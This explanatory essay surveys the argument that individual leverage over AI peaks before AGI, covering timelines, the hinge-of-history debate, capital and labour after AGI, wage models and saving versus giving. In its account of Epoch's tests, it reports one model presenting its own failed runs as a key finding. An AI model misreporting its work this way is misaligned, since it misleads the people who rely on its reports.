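# The argument that individual influence over AI peaks in the years just before AGI

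## What does the argument claim, and why think these years are special?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work, or on some definitions most cognitive work, at least as well as people. Since 2024 several writers have argued that people who want to affect how AI turns out should act in the few years before AGI arrives, because one person's effort may count for little afterwards. The argument circulates mainly in and around effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its two main sources are Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and L Rudolf L, who published the essay "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI" in December 2024.

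A few terms recur. Leverage is how much one person's extra effort or money changes the outcome. Labour is human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital means factories, data centres, software and other produced means of production, and the money that can buy them; Rudolf's worry is that AI will let the owners of capital do without labour. Lock-in is a state in which institutions, values or the distribution of power become very hard to change. The argument then runs as follows:

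1. AGI may come within years.
2. Choices made around its arrival will be hard to reverse.
3. Few people now work on those choices.
4. After AGI, individual effort will buy less influence than it does today.
5. So people who want to influence the outcome should put impact now ahead of later plans.

Premises 1 to 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, only a few thousand people work on its risks, and the rules that governments write for it in the next five years last a century. A person in 2032 might still have more leverage than the same person today, because she could put AI workers on the problem. Todd himself says in his 2025 primer for 80,000 Hours, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, that continued progress would give readers "far more leverage in the future", with hundreds of digital workers to direct.

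The premises also support different kinds of urgency. If AGI is near, plans that take too long are ruled out, but this is no reason to act this year rather than next. If the choices are irreversible, people need to be in position when governments and companies make them, which could be after AGI. If the field is neglected, people have reason to join before it fills up, even if AGI is thirty years away. Only a coming loss of leverage is a reason to use one's effort now instead of building up the ability to help later.

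### How soon AGI might come

Todd bases his case for an early date on two growth rates. He estimates that the computing power used to train AI models grows fourfold each year and that the efficiency of the algorithms triples. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing computing power roughly twelvefold a year. By the end of 2024, leading models matched human experts on coding and AI research-engineering tasks that take under two hours. Todd extended the trends and saw a good chance that by 2028 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would complete multi-week projects on a computer.

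The same trends lead him to expect a short window. Growth at this pace needs an ever larger share of GDP and ever more researchers, and he expected both to hit bottlenecks around 2028–32. He concludes that, "to a first approximation", either AGI arrives within about five years or progress slows significantly. The chance of AGI in any given year is highest while the inputs are growing fastest.

How soon the bottleneck slows progress depends on how much money AI earns. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd pointed out that revenue at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been growing tenfold each year for three years, and that AI companies spend such revenue on more chips. If that continues, the slowdown will come later than his primer implied. He still thought scaling could become too expensive and progress could level off, potentially for several decades.

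80,000 Hours reorganised itself around this outlook in March 2025. In its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it originally described AGI by 2030 as plausible, and the copy it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum keeps that wording. The version on its own site now has "within the next decade" instead. According to a footnote there, after January 2026 the organisation came to consider AGI more likely to arrive in 2030–35 than in the years up to 2030, though it gives each period a probability of less than half.

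Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a more dramatic forecast in May 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved, and gave 30% for 2027. Much of his evidence comes from tests of the skills that AI research needs:

- METR, a research group, measures the length of task (in skilled human working time) that AI completes with 50% reliability. The figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.
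- On an Anthropic test of speeding up training code, the company's models went from a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- AI agents that tried to fine-tune small language models (to train them further for particular tasks) scored 25–28%, against 51% for versions that human researchers had tuned.

Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the trend would, if anything, speed up. He works for a company that profits from such progress, but he based his case mainly on public results. His own reservation, in May, was that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. He expects this to matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. If automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has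 some fundamental flaw.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He defines transformative AI as systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of science and technology. His median date for it is 2038, though he could not rule out its arrival in nine months.

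One could accept both Clark's date of 2028 and Ord's of 2038, because Clark is forecasting an event inside a laboratory and Ord is forecasting a change in the world outside it. The main dispute is over whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI does AI research itself. Todd thinks one is plausible, since automation could expand the AI research workforce by a factor of 10 to 1,000, while Ord thinks one is credible but unlikely. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes from small tweaks, which current models may manage, or from rare new ideas. He also expects that even a superintelligent system would be like a brilliant new graduate when it left the data centre, and would need six months to twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

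These differences affect what "before AGI" means. Todd wrote in 2025 that the agents he expected by 2028 would satisfy many people's definition of AGI, even if they remained limited in many ways. In 2026 he thought AI was still a long way from doing most jobs. Whether the crucial period seems nearly over or hardly begun could therefore depend on how strictly someone defines AGI. The argument depends less on the label than on three events, which could be years apart: AI takes over AI research, somebody deploys a system that can lock in a future, and AI replaces human labour.

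### Why the choices might last, and who is working on them

One reason 80,000 Hours gave for its new strategy is that there is a window to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". The announcement contains no argument for this claim, which is modest. Early rules often persist because people build on them, but legislatures can amend laws.

Todd's primer has a stronger version. He expects the most pivotal moments to come when someone first deploys systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, the first country to harness it might threaten to gain a decisive military advantage, and dictators or companies could use AI agents to entrench themselves. The outcome would be hard to reverse because its opponents would have lost the power to undo it. The risk of lock-in is a reason to care about the period around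 AGI, but it does not by itself put the peak of influence before AGI, since Todd expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives.

Todd argues that the field is neglected because only a few thousand people work full time on the risks, compared with the millions who work on issues such as international development and climate change. He writes that a newcomer could still be one of under 10,000. This premise is the easiest to accept today, but it will also go out of date the fastest, partly because 80,000 Hours exists to recruit more people. The organisation acknowledged that its shift towards AI would leave other problems more neglected. One reader objected on the forum that if transformative AI is five years off, specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics need to be doing their best work now.

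Having few people in the field does not guarantee that each has useful influence either. Todd warns that it is extremely hard to know whether a given action makes things better or worse.

### Whether this is the most influential time in history

The idea that the present is special is older than the current AI boom. The economist Robin Hanson has called our era the "dreamtime", and the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". Another philosopher, William MacAskill, examined the idea more carefully in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He calls one time more influential than another if an altruist would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct use, to a like-minded person living then. This definition applies leverage to whole eras, and it depends on knowledge as well as events. A hunter-gatherer who could have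 shaped all of history, but had no way of knowing that, would not count as influential in this sense.

MacAskill's main objection is about base rates. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries, he gives each century the same prior chance, 1/*n*, of being the most influential. A 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years implies an expected million centuries, and even if only the first tenth of them are candidates, the prior is 1 in 100,000. Evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires a Bayes factor of about 10,000. But many periods, such as the Reformation and the world wars, must have looked pivotal to the people living through them. MacAskill supposes that a century has a 1% chance of looking like the turning point when it is not.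 The Bayes factor is then only 100, which raises the probability to 1 in 1,000. His overall estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

Ord replied under the post that its conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once, so early centuries deserve more weight. Suppose such an event has a constant but unknown chance of happening in each period, and *n* periods have passed without it. Under Laplace's law of succession, a standard rule for such cases, the chance for the next period is 1/(*n*+2). Ord prefers a variant that gives 1/(2*n*+2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. Ord would rather count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 5% or 2.5%.

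MacAskill answered that they were estimating different things. Ord's number is the chance that a pivotal event happens this century, and such an event could be likely even if nobody alive can do anything about it. He added that, by Ord's rule, the first human should have thought she had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord said he would not use the rule for ordinary superlatives, and objected that MacAskill's prior makes extinction in the next century almost impossible whatever the evidence. But Ord also admitted that his own rule implies the pivotal event should have happened long ago. Both priors have problems, and figures like one in a million or 5% are a weak basis for a decision.

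MacAskill had argued by induction that influence grows with knowledge, so people in the future will be able to do more good with the same resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same circle, objected that this leaves out diminishing returns. Founding a field such as AI safety does much more good per person than enlarging it by 1% once it is established. Earlier eras also had smaller populations, so each person was a larger share of the whole. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present to work directly on reducing long-run existential risk. MacAskill conceded that these were powerful considerations and that he should have included them. They support the idea that leverage falls as a field grows, but they also suggest that the peak may already have passed.

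MacAskill kept his conclusion in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the book chapter that grew out of the post, and called Ord's prior a "red herring". He thought the best argument against his view was one he credits to Hanson, that growth is now unusually fast and cannot stay so. If the world economy grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times its present output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth also means that humanity is moving quickly through the possible inventions and is more likely to hit on a critical one. MacAskill accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but not that this singles out people alive today.

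His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* puts more emphasis on urgency. According to a critical review, Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a key strain of the book is the claim that society is relatively plastic now and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. The reviewer calls these claims contentious. Three years later, 80,000 Hours described a broadly similar window.

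The base-rate objection is weaker against career decisions than one would expect from its numbers. Someone deciding whether to act in 2027 or 2040 is comparing two points in one working life, and needs no view about the next million centuries. MacAskill anticipates a version of this reply. He argues that anyone who believes AGI will settle the whole future must also believe that this is the most influential time ever, so the improbability of the second belief counts against the first. His argument applies to permanent lock-in, but not to the more modest claim that early laws and norms will last for some decades.

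He also complained that the evidence for a turning point was informal argument, generally not based on data or extrapolated trends. That complaint no longer applies to the arrival of AGI, since Todd and Clark both argue from measured trends, but their case for lock-in remains informal.

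## Why would one person's effort count for less after AGI?

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) makes the fullest case that individual effort will count for less. He assumes that AI will do the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human labour has almost no market value. This condition, which he calls labour-replacing AI, is stricter than many definitions of AGI, and most of his conclusions depend on it. He infers that money will buy results more easily than ever, while people without money will find it much harder to gain or use power.

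### Money and talent

Rich people and companies can buy factories and data centres fairly easily, but they struggle to turn money into first-rate work. Rudolf gives three reasons: people who lack talent in a field are bad at judging it in others, talented people are rare, and many of the best care more about a mission or a craft than about pay.

Rudolf's main example is the rocket industry. Blue Origin started in 2000, two years before SpaceX, when its founder Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion. Rudolf writes that Blue Origin also had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has dominated it. One commenter disputed the funding claim, saying that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin, though SpaceX's money may have come with more obligations. The comparison does not appear in the version of the essay that Rudolf published in 2025. The original also uses an older example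 that makes the same point without relying on the disputed claim, in which the Wright brothers worked from a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded operation.

Labour-replacing AI would remove these limits, mainly because software is easy to copy. Today many investors compete for one star researcher. If the star were an AI, everyone with enough money for chips could run a copy. Competition between the copies would push down the price. They would also do any work the customer wanted that their safety training allowed, while a great mathematician might refuse a dull job. Rudolf admits that it may remain hard to tell which AI is best.

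Another commenter objected that large companies already lose to upstarts despite having more money and talent. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, owned DeepMind, and built its own chips and data centres, yet the commenter judged it behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This case is harder for Rudolf to explain than SpaceX, because Google did not lack talent. If large organisations lose because they decide slowly or protect their existing products, cheap AI workers will not fix the problem, at least until the organisations let AI make the decisions too.

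Other critics think "capital" is too broad. Once AI makes labour cheap, they expect value to move to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity and rare earth minerals. That could divide the companies that are powerful now. Walmart, Amazon and Apple need ordinary people with money to spend, so they would have reason to resist companies that could do without such customers. Rudolf replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. He is right, but he also predicts that today's owners will keep their advantage permanently, and the owners of a supermarket chain might not. Still, a fight between owners of different kinds of capital would not obviously help somebody who has none.

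### Why states might stop investing in people

States have come to care more about their people over the past few centuries, which Rudolf attributes to Enlightenment values, greater wealth and self-interest. AI should add to the wealth, and he finds its effect on values hard to predict, but he worries that it could weaken the self-interest. To compete with other states, an industrial state needs skilled workers, scientists and middle-class customers, so it gains by educating people and leaving them some freedom. If AI does the work, a state that spends less on people and more on AI outcompetes the others.

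People would also lose their means of pressure. Strikes in important industries and threatened coups work because the state needs the workers and soldiers. Citizens can also promise a government that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years. None of this works when AI can run both the economy and the army. Rudolf considers democracy the best remaining protection, but only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. He wants people to lock in the state's benevolence while they still have leverage.

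*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops this account of incentives into a theory (Laine is Rudolf's surname). It compares AI to oil. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, which economists call the resource curse. A government that lives on oil revenue does not need to tax its citizens, so it earns nothing by building schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentives of states and companies in the same way, but more severely, because oil can run out and people still have to extract it. They argue that even though parents may still want human teachers, governments will have no economic reason to fund the schools.

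*The Intelligence Curse* predicts "pyramid replacement" in large companies. A company first hires fewer junior staff, without having to fire anyone, because AI does entry-level work more cheaply. As AI improves, managers use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion to lay off the lowest layers. Layoffs then move upwards until only the top executives remain, and in a few companies even they are replaced. Competition drives each step, because a company that keeps its people has higher costs than its rivals. Regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the process down.

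The evidence from oil states for a "resource curse" is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person (slightly above $8,000) and had each been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea reduced infant mortality only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers decide how much to spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their own survival. So resource wealth does not by itself make rulers neglect their people. But if rulers spend on welfare because they fear their people, an army of obedient machines would remove one reason to spend.

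Norway escaped the resource curse, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic avoided this. This supports acting before AGI, since institutions may be much harder to build once the money arrives. It also means the theory applies less widely, because some countries already have such institutions.

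Drago and Laine also propose a way to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. If rich countries come to depend on taxing AI companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, their governments will need working taxpayers much less.

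### Whether wages would collapse

People who accept that AGI is coming disagree about how much of its value labour would lose. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimated a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100 years.

His model starts from a standard production function, *Y* = *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital, and *a* and *b* are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, *aAL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>. Because *a* is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage, and AGI would in effect add an enormous amount of labour.

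Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and capital stays the same, wages fall by about 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages still fall by about 37%, because land and other fixed resources have not grown. Technology would have to become about 1.6 times as productive to offset that 37% fall.

Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years, since AI would speed up research too. But he does not expect this to last, because innovation has physical limits, much as in the growth argument MacAskill credits to Hanson. When innovation slows, scarce land and energy will push wages down. In a human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce. AGI workers may need less energy than a human body, so they could keep working for wages too low for people to live on.

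Many economists would respond by citing comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't keep wages above any particular level, so there may always be useful work for a person to do, but it might not pay enough to buy food.

One critic of his estimate accepted this point but thought he had put AI in the wrong part of the equation. Machines are capital, and more capital has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. The critic also expected AI to take over jobs unevenly. Call-centre jobs would soon disappear, but doctors would stay for quite some time because the profession requires a licence, patients value human contact and mistakes have serious consequences. Other workers would move up to managing teams of AI agents, and many would start companies. Eventually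 humanity would act as a board of directors for a fully automated economy.

Whether AI behaves like labour or capital in the model depends on how much it still needs people. Power looms and trains raised wages partly because someone had to run them. AI fits the critic's account if it needs an operator, and Barnett's if it doesn't. The last stage of the critic's forecast also supports a good deal of Rudolf's argument, because a board of directors answers to owners, and people who own nothing would have little say.

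Barnett said he was forecasting wages, not welfare. People might live comfortably on dividends, government payments and charity. Rudolf agrees that material comfort may not be the problem. But people who live on state payments cannot threaten to withhold their work if the payments stop.

### Routes to outsized success

In a review of his essay a year after it appeared, Rudolf wrote that its subject had been power, ambition and dynamism, and complained that readers had mostly discussed personal savings and inequality. He wanted to know whether institutions would still have reason to treat people well, whether someone could still start with nothing and change the world, and whether society could keep changing at all. He admitted he did not know how far competition between institutions explains why modern ones treat people well, and his prediction about states depends heavily on that.

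Rudolf's discussion of ambition is the part most relevant to individual leverage. He thinks much change comes from outsiders who achieve extraordinary success, because people who already hold power seldom want big changes. He goes through the ways outsiders achieve that success.

Starting a company has become easier because AI lets a small team do more without hiring. He expects it to become harder again if investors can fund hundreds of AI-run startups with no human founder. Founders would be needed for longer if AI remained a tool that someone had to direct.

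Thinkers such as Friedrich Hayek and John Rawls had influence because they offered whole worldviews when genius was rare. If AI writes a great many ideologies, any single one might not stand out. Rudolf is less sure of this, because the spread of ideas depends on culture as well as correctness. He suggests that the same reasoning may apply to founding a religion, while rising within an existing one is more like politics.

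Military conquest has rarely been a route to power since Napoleon, because a modern army needs a large industrial base. AI could make coups easier, since fewer people would have to cooperate. It could also make them harder, because software can enforce permissions more strictly than custom does.

Rudolf expects politics to change least, because most voters probably want a human in office and politicians make the rules about what AI may do. Cheap AI could also lower the cost of campaigning, unless the best systems are so expensive that only rich candidates can afford them. He recommends that people with political skill join organisations where that skill is rare and wait for AI employees to make subject expertise less important. If he is right, some people would gain influence when AGI arrives, which is an exception to his general rule.

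His boldest forecast, made in 2024, was that the era of human achievement in the hard sciences would probably end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. When he and Drago revised the essay four months later, they softened "will probably" to "may". In mathematics, the original wording has held up better. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reported in December that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

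In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

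At that price, money can buy mathematical talent, as Rudolf predicted, but people who are not rich can buy it too, which he emphasised less. The advantage of owning capital depends on whether the companies sell the best models or keep them in-house, as they had with the ones Alpöge used.

These results have not ended all human achievement in mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, sees human understanding as part of a proof's value. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wrote that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them for all sorts of new things, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Mathematics is also the easiest test for Rudolf's forecast, because a computer can check a proof. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, so AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about their field.

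### Partial and full replacement

Several of Rudolf's conclusions follow even if AI replaces only some labour. Copying AI lowers the price of whatever skills it has, companies need fewer junior staff, and founders can do more with small teams. Some effects favour people without money. For example, a person with a good model may be able to defend themselves in court against a company that used to win by overwhelming opponents with paperwork. Rudolf counts this as an important benefit.

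But partial replacement can also strengthen workers. The tasks that AI cannot do limit how much gets done overall, so people who can do them may charge more, and they can still strike. A state loses its economic reason to invest in people only when AI can do nearly all the work, including that of soldiers and officials. Outsiders still have a chance until AI is better than they are at founding companies, winning followers and choosing what to work on. Before then, AI may increase what one determined person can do.

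Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In the published talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applies this even to AI that improves itself. His reasoning, as Downes (2026) summarises it, is that the bottlenecks are in decisions, testing, evaluation and other processes that have to happen outside the laboratory. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically, but he thinks AI will amplify what people can do, so he wants them to build skills that complement it.

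His argument is strongest against the idea of a deadline. Labour could still lose its value over several decades as companies and governments reorganise around AI, and Drago and Laine also describe a process in stages. Individual leverage would then shrink gradually, with no single date by which everyone had to act.

Tests of AI on office work fit Narayanan's picture so far. In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that published Barnett's forecast, reported how models did on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the standards for human employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key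 finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Meeting that standard matters more than the average score, because a person has to check and repair any work that falls below it. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

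These are all tasks that people do on a computer, where AI would probably replace them first. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition, but noted that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

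AI has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians before it could reliably do the work of a research assistant. Rudolf's emphasis on tasks with clear measures of success explains this better than pyramid replacement, in which AI replaces the most junior staff first and works its way up. It also means that people may lose leverage in an order that has little to do with seniority. A brilliant mathematician could lose it years before an organiser or a civil servant whose work depends on trust and judgement.

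## Should people save money for afterwards, or act now?

L Rudolf L argues against getting rich first, even if money will buy results more easily after AGI while labour loses its power. He writes that he would be sad if his essay led a reader to take a job in quantitative finance, and slightly sad if somebody about to do something ambitious about AI joined Anthropic to build up savings instead. He accepts that the next two to ten years matter more than usual for personal finances, but he thinks AI could offer ambitious newcomers the last and greatest of the openings that industrialisation and the internet once gave them.

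Rudolf explained in the comments that money may buy more work after AGI, but that influence depends on how much everyone else is spending. He agreed that, for individuals and most organisations, trying to influence AI now probably achieves more than competing later with the rest of the world's savings. He was less sure about large foundations. He also suspected that many people who cite AI as their reason for taking a well-paid job really want security and status. He advised people not working on AI to build up connections, money and skills, with connections first because they would still help if politics counted for more than wealth.

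### Todd's case for saving

The advice in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) sounds more cautious. Todd recommended saving more because he expected AGI to raise wages at first and then make them collapse. He also recommended pursuing time-sensitive goals sooner, such as career moves and immigration.

He defended this advice in August 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. Some goals, such as immigration, cannot wait. Todd thinks citizens of countries with a lot of AI wealth will have a better claim to a share of it, and he guessed that someone who enters the United States on a work visa needs five to seven years before applying for citizenship.

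The usual objection to saving is that AGI will bring either death or abundance, and money is useless in both cases. Todd replied that AGI might not come soon. Someone who spends 20% more each year for five years gains perhaps an extra holiday, but someone who spends all their savings could end up without a pension. He said that in Merton's portfolio problem, a standard model of how much to save and invest, even a sizeable chance that money will stop being useful raises optimal spending by only 1% or 2%.

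A third possibility is that money stays useful. Todd expects a huge investment boom as companies build chips, power plants and robots. Capital would be scarce for a while, so savings might grow 100-fold or more. They could also buy things that nobody can buy today, such as extra years of healthy life.

The 100-fold figure is a guess, and it matters less to someone who wants to influence the future than to someone who wants medical treatment and cares how much her money will buy. Influence depends on a person's share of the world's wealth, which does not change if everybody else's investments also grow 100-fold.

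### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in a comment on Rudolf's essay that saving money to spend after AGI is a bad strategy. The saver may have died in a war over AGI or because people lost control of it. Wealth may stop being useful if AI plans the whole economy, or if the people who control AGI reward loyalty to themselves. Or everyone may be so rich that extra savings hardly matter.

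A calculation in Rudolf's essay supports the last possibility. The wealth of American billionaires would have to double 16 times before giving away 1% of it could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. If it doubled every six months, this would take eight years.

One commenter, whose reasoning closely resembles Todd's, replied that people should plan for long futures they can affect. A saver can mostly ignore an early death unless it is by far the most likely outcome. Another reader pointed out an exception, since money can also change the probability of the catastrophe. The choice between saving and funding work on AI risk therefore depends on how much the money would change that probability.

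Whether abundance makes savings unimportant depends on what the saver wants. Most selfish wants are soon satisfied. Kokotajlo observed that a person with half a planet and superintelligent servants would live about as well as one with a whole planet. But for scope-sensitive aims, twice the resources achieve roughly twice as much. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, or wants distant galaxies used according to her values, could always use more.

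Some selfish desires may also be scope-sensitive. A commenter suggested that a larger fortune might buy the energy for a longer life. Kokotajlo conceded that a whole planet could then be worth nearly twice as much as half of one, provided that lifespan depended on money rather than on a government-guaranteed right.

Kokotajlo's main argument for altruists was about competition. He guessed that people are spending billions of dollars to influence how AGI turns out, while saving about a hundred trillion by default. An altruist today can lobby AI companies to change the documents that set out how their models should behave. When one reader doubted having much control over that, Kokotajlo answered that however little influence people have now, they will have orders of magnitude less afterwards.

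### What $1 million would buy

The commenter who resembles Todd tried to quantify this. The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is a share of 2 in a billion. If good investments roughly offset the risk of confiscation, that share stays the same. Less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic causes, and very little of that goes to the long-term future, so an altruist could make favourable trades with people who care mainly about their own surroundings. For instance, they could keep the Earth while she gets more of space. The commenter thought such trades might multiply her influence by ten, to 2 in 100 million.

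The commenter assumed that donors will provide about $10 billion for AI safety before lock-in. One million dollars is a ten-thousandth of that, which is 50,000 times larger than its share of world wealth. But providing a ten-thousandth of the spending does not mean determining a ten-thousandth of the outcome. The commenter guessed that a further $10 billion would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, so $1 million would reduce it by one in a million. On these numbers, giving now is 50 times better than saving, which the commenter rounded to about 100.

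The assumptions under which saving wins are easier to see in a formula. Saving is better if

*s* × *m* × *g* × *p* > *r*

where *s* is the saver's present share of world wealth, *m* is the multiplier from trade, *g* is the factor by which her share grows, *p* is the probability that she keeps her property, and *r* is the reduction in risk from giving the money now. With the commenter's figures, *g* × *p* has to exceed 50. If she has an even chance of keeping her property, her share must grow more than 100-fold, on top of any growth in the world economy. Saving would also win, even with an unchanged share and secure property, if the extra $10 billion reduced risk by less than 0.02 percentage points.

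Nobody has measured how much AI safety spending reduces existential risk, so that last condition is hard to rule out. The commenter thought reasonable people could reach the opposite conclusion and would not have put everything into giving now.

The formula also treats every future in which humanity survives as equally good. A reader of *Contra MacAskill on saving money* pointed out that MacAskill thinks these futures vary enormously in value, which makes saving more attractive. The piece itself calls investing in AI to give more away later "a really bad bet", partly because the investment may speed up the problem.

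Suppose the average surviving future is only 1% as good as the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one in a million then gains one part in 100 million of the best future. The saver's share of 2 in 100 million, if she could put it to the best use, would be worth twice as much. A donor who shares MacAskill's view could instead spend the money now on influencing which values companies give their AI systems, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much that would achieve.

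### The "permanent underclass"

By early 2026, the worry about savings had become a Silicon Valley meme that people supposedly had only a few years to escape a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to it twice.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), he gave eight reasons to doubt that today's inequality would become permanent. He found taxation quite likely. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism produces growth, and they may be less generous to immortal billionaires whom the economy no longer needs. If taxes pushed the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, fortunes would shrink as a share of the total. Rudolf is less hopeful and relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes large past reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost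 never to political choice.

Alexander also suggested an action that doesn't require a fortune. The White House could send AI companies a polite letter asking them to train their models to put the US government's instructions above the company's. He thought this would be an easy request now and might have enormous consequences later. It would help ordinary people only if the government stayed democratic, but it is an example of influence that may be easy to exert for only a short time.

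His second reply, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), argued that the meme exploits well-off people's fear of missing out on becoming oligarchs. He wrote that most futures end in extinction or in plenty for everyone, and that even if oligarchs took over, some would be generous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so he reasoned that the worst case would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. One reader who sided with Rudolf objected that this argument relies on rich people's generosity to distant strangers, which may not survive the cultural changes that AI brings. One person's pledge is also weak evidence of how an entire ruling class would behave.

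Alexander argues that if these years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to change the world. Anyone who could still change the world later would become rich, because other people would pay her to do it or to refrain.

This does not always follow. Voters and judges can change things but are not allowed to sell their decisions, and somebody who prevents a pandemic cannot easily charge the people they saved. Rudolf also expects AI to affect politics less than any other route to power. A bigger problem is that the inference applies only to people who fail to get rich before AGI. If money buys superhuman work after AGI, anyone who made a fortune beforehand can still use it to change the world. Alexander also has to show that influence is cheaper now, and the $1 million comparison supports that better than his proof does.

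He also appeals to pride. Historians across a settled galaxy may study this generation closely, and he doubts anyone will want to be remembered for spending their life on business software to get a slightly bigger moon.

### Patient investors

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give a more serious reason to care about capital. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. In their view, once machines can do all the work, extra capital will no longer need extra workers, and nothing will correct the concentration.

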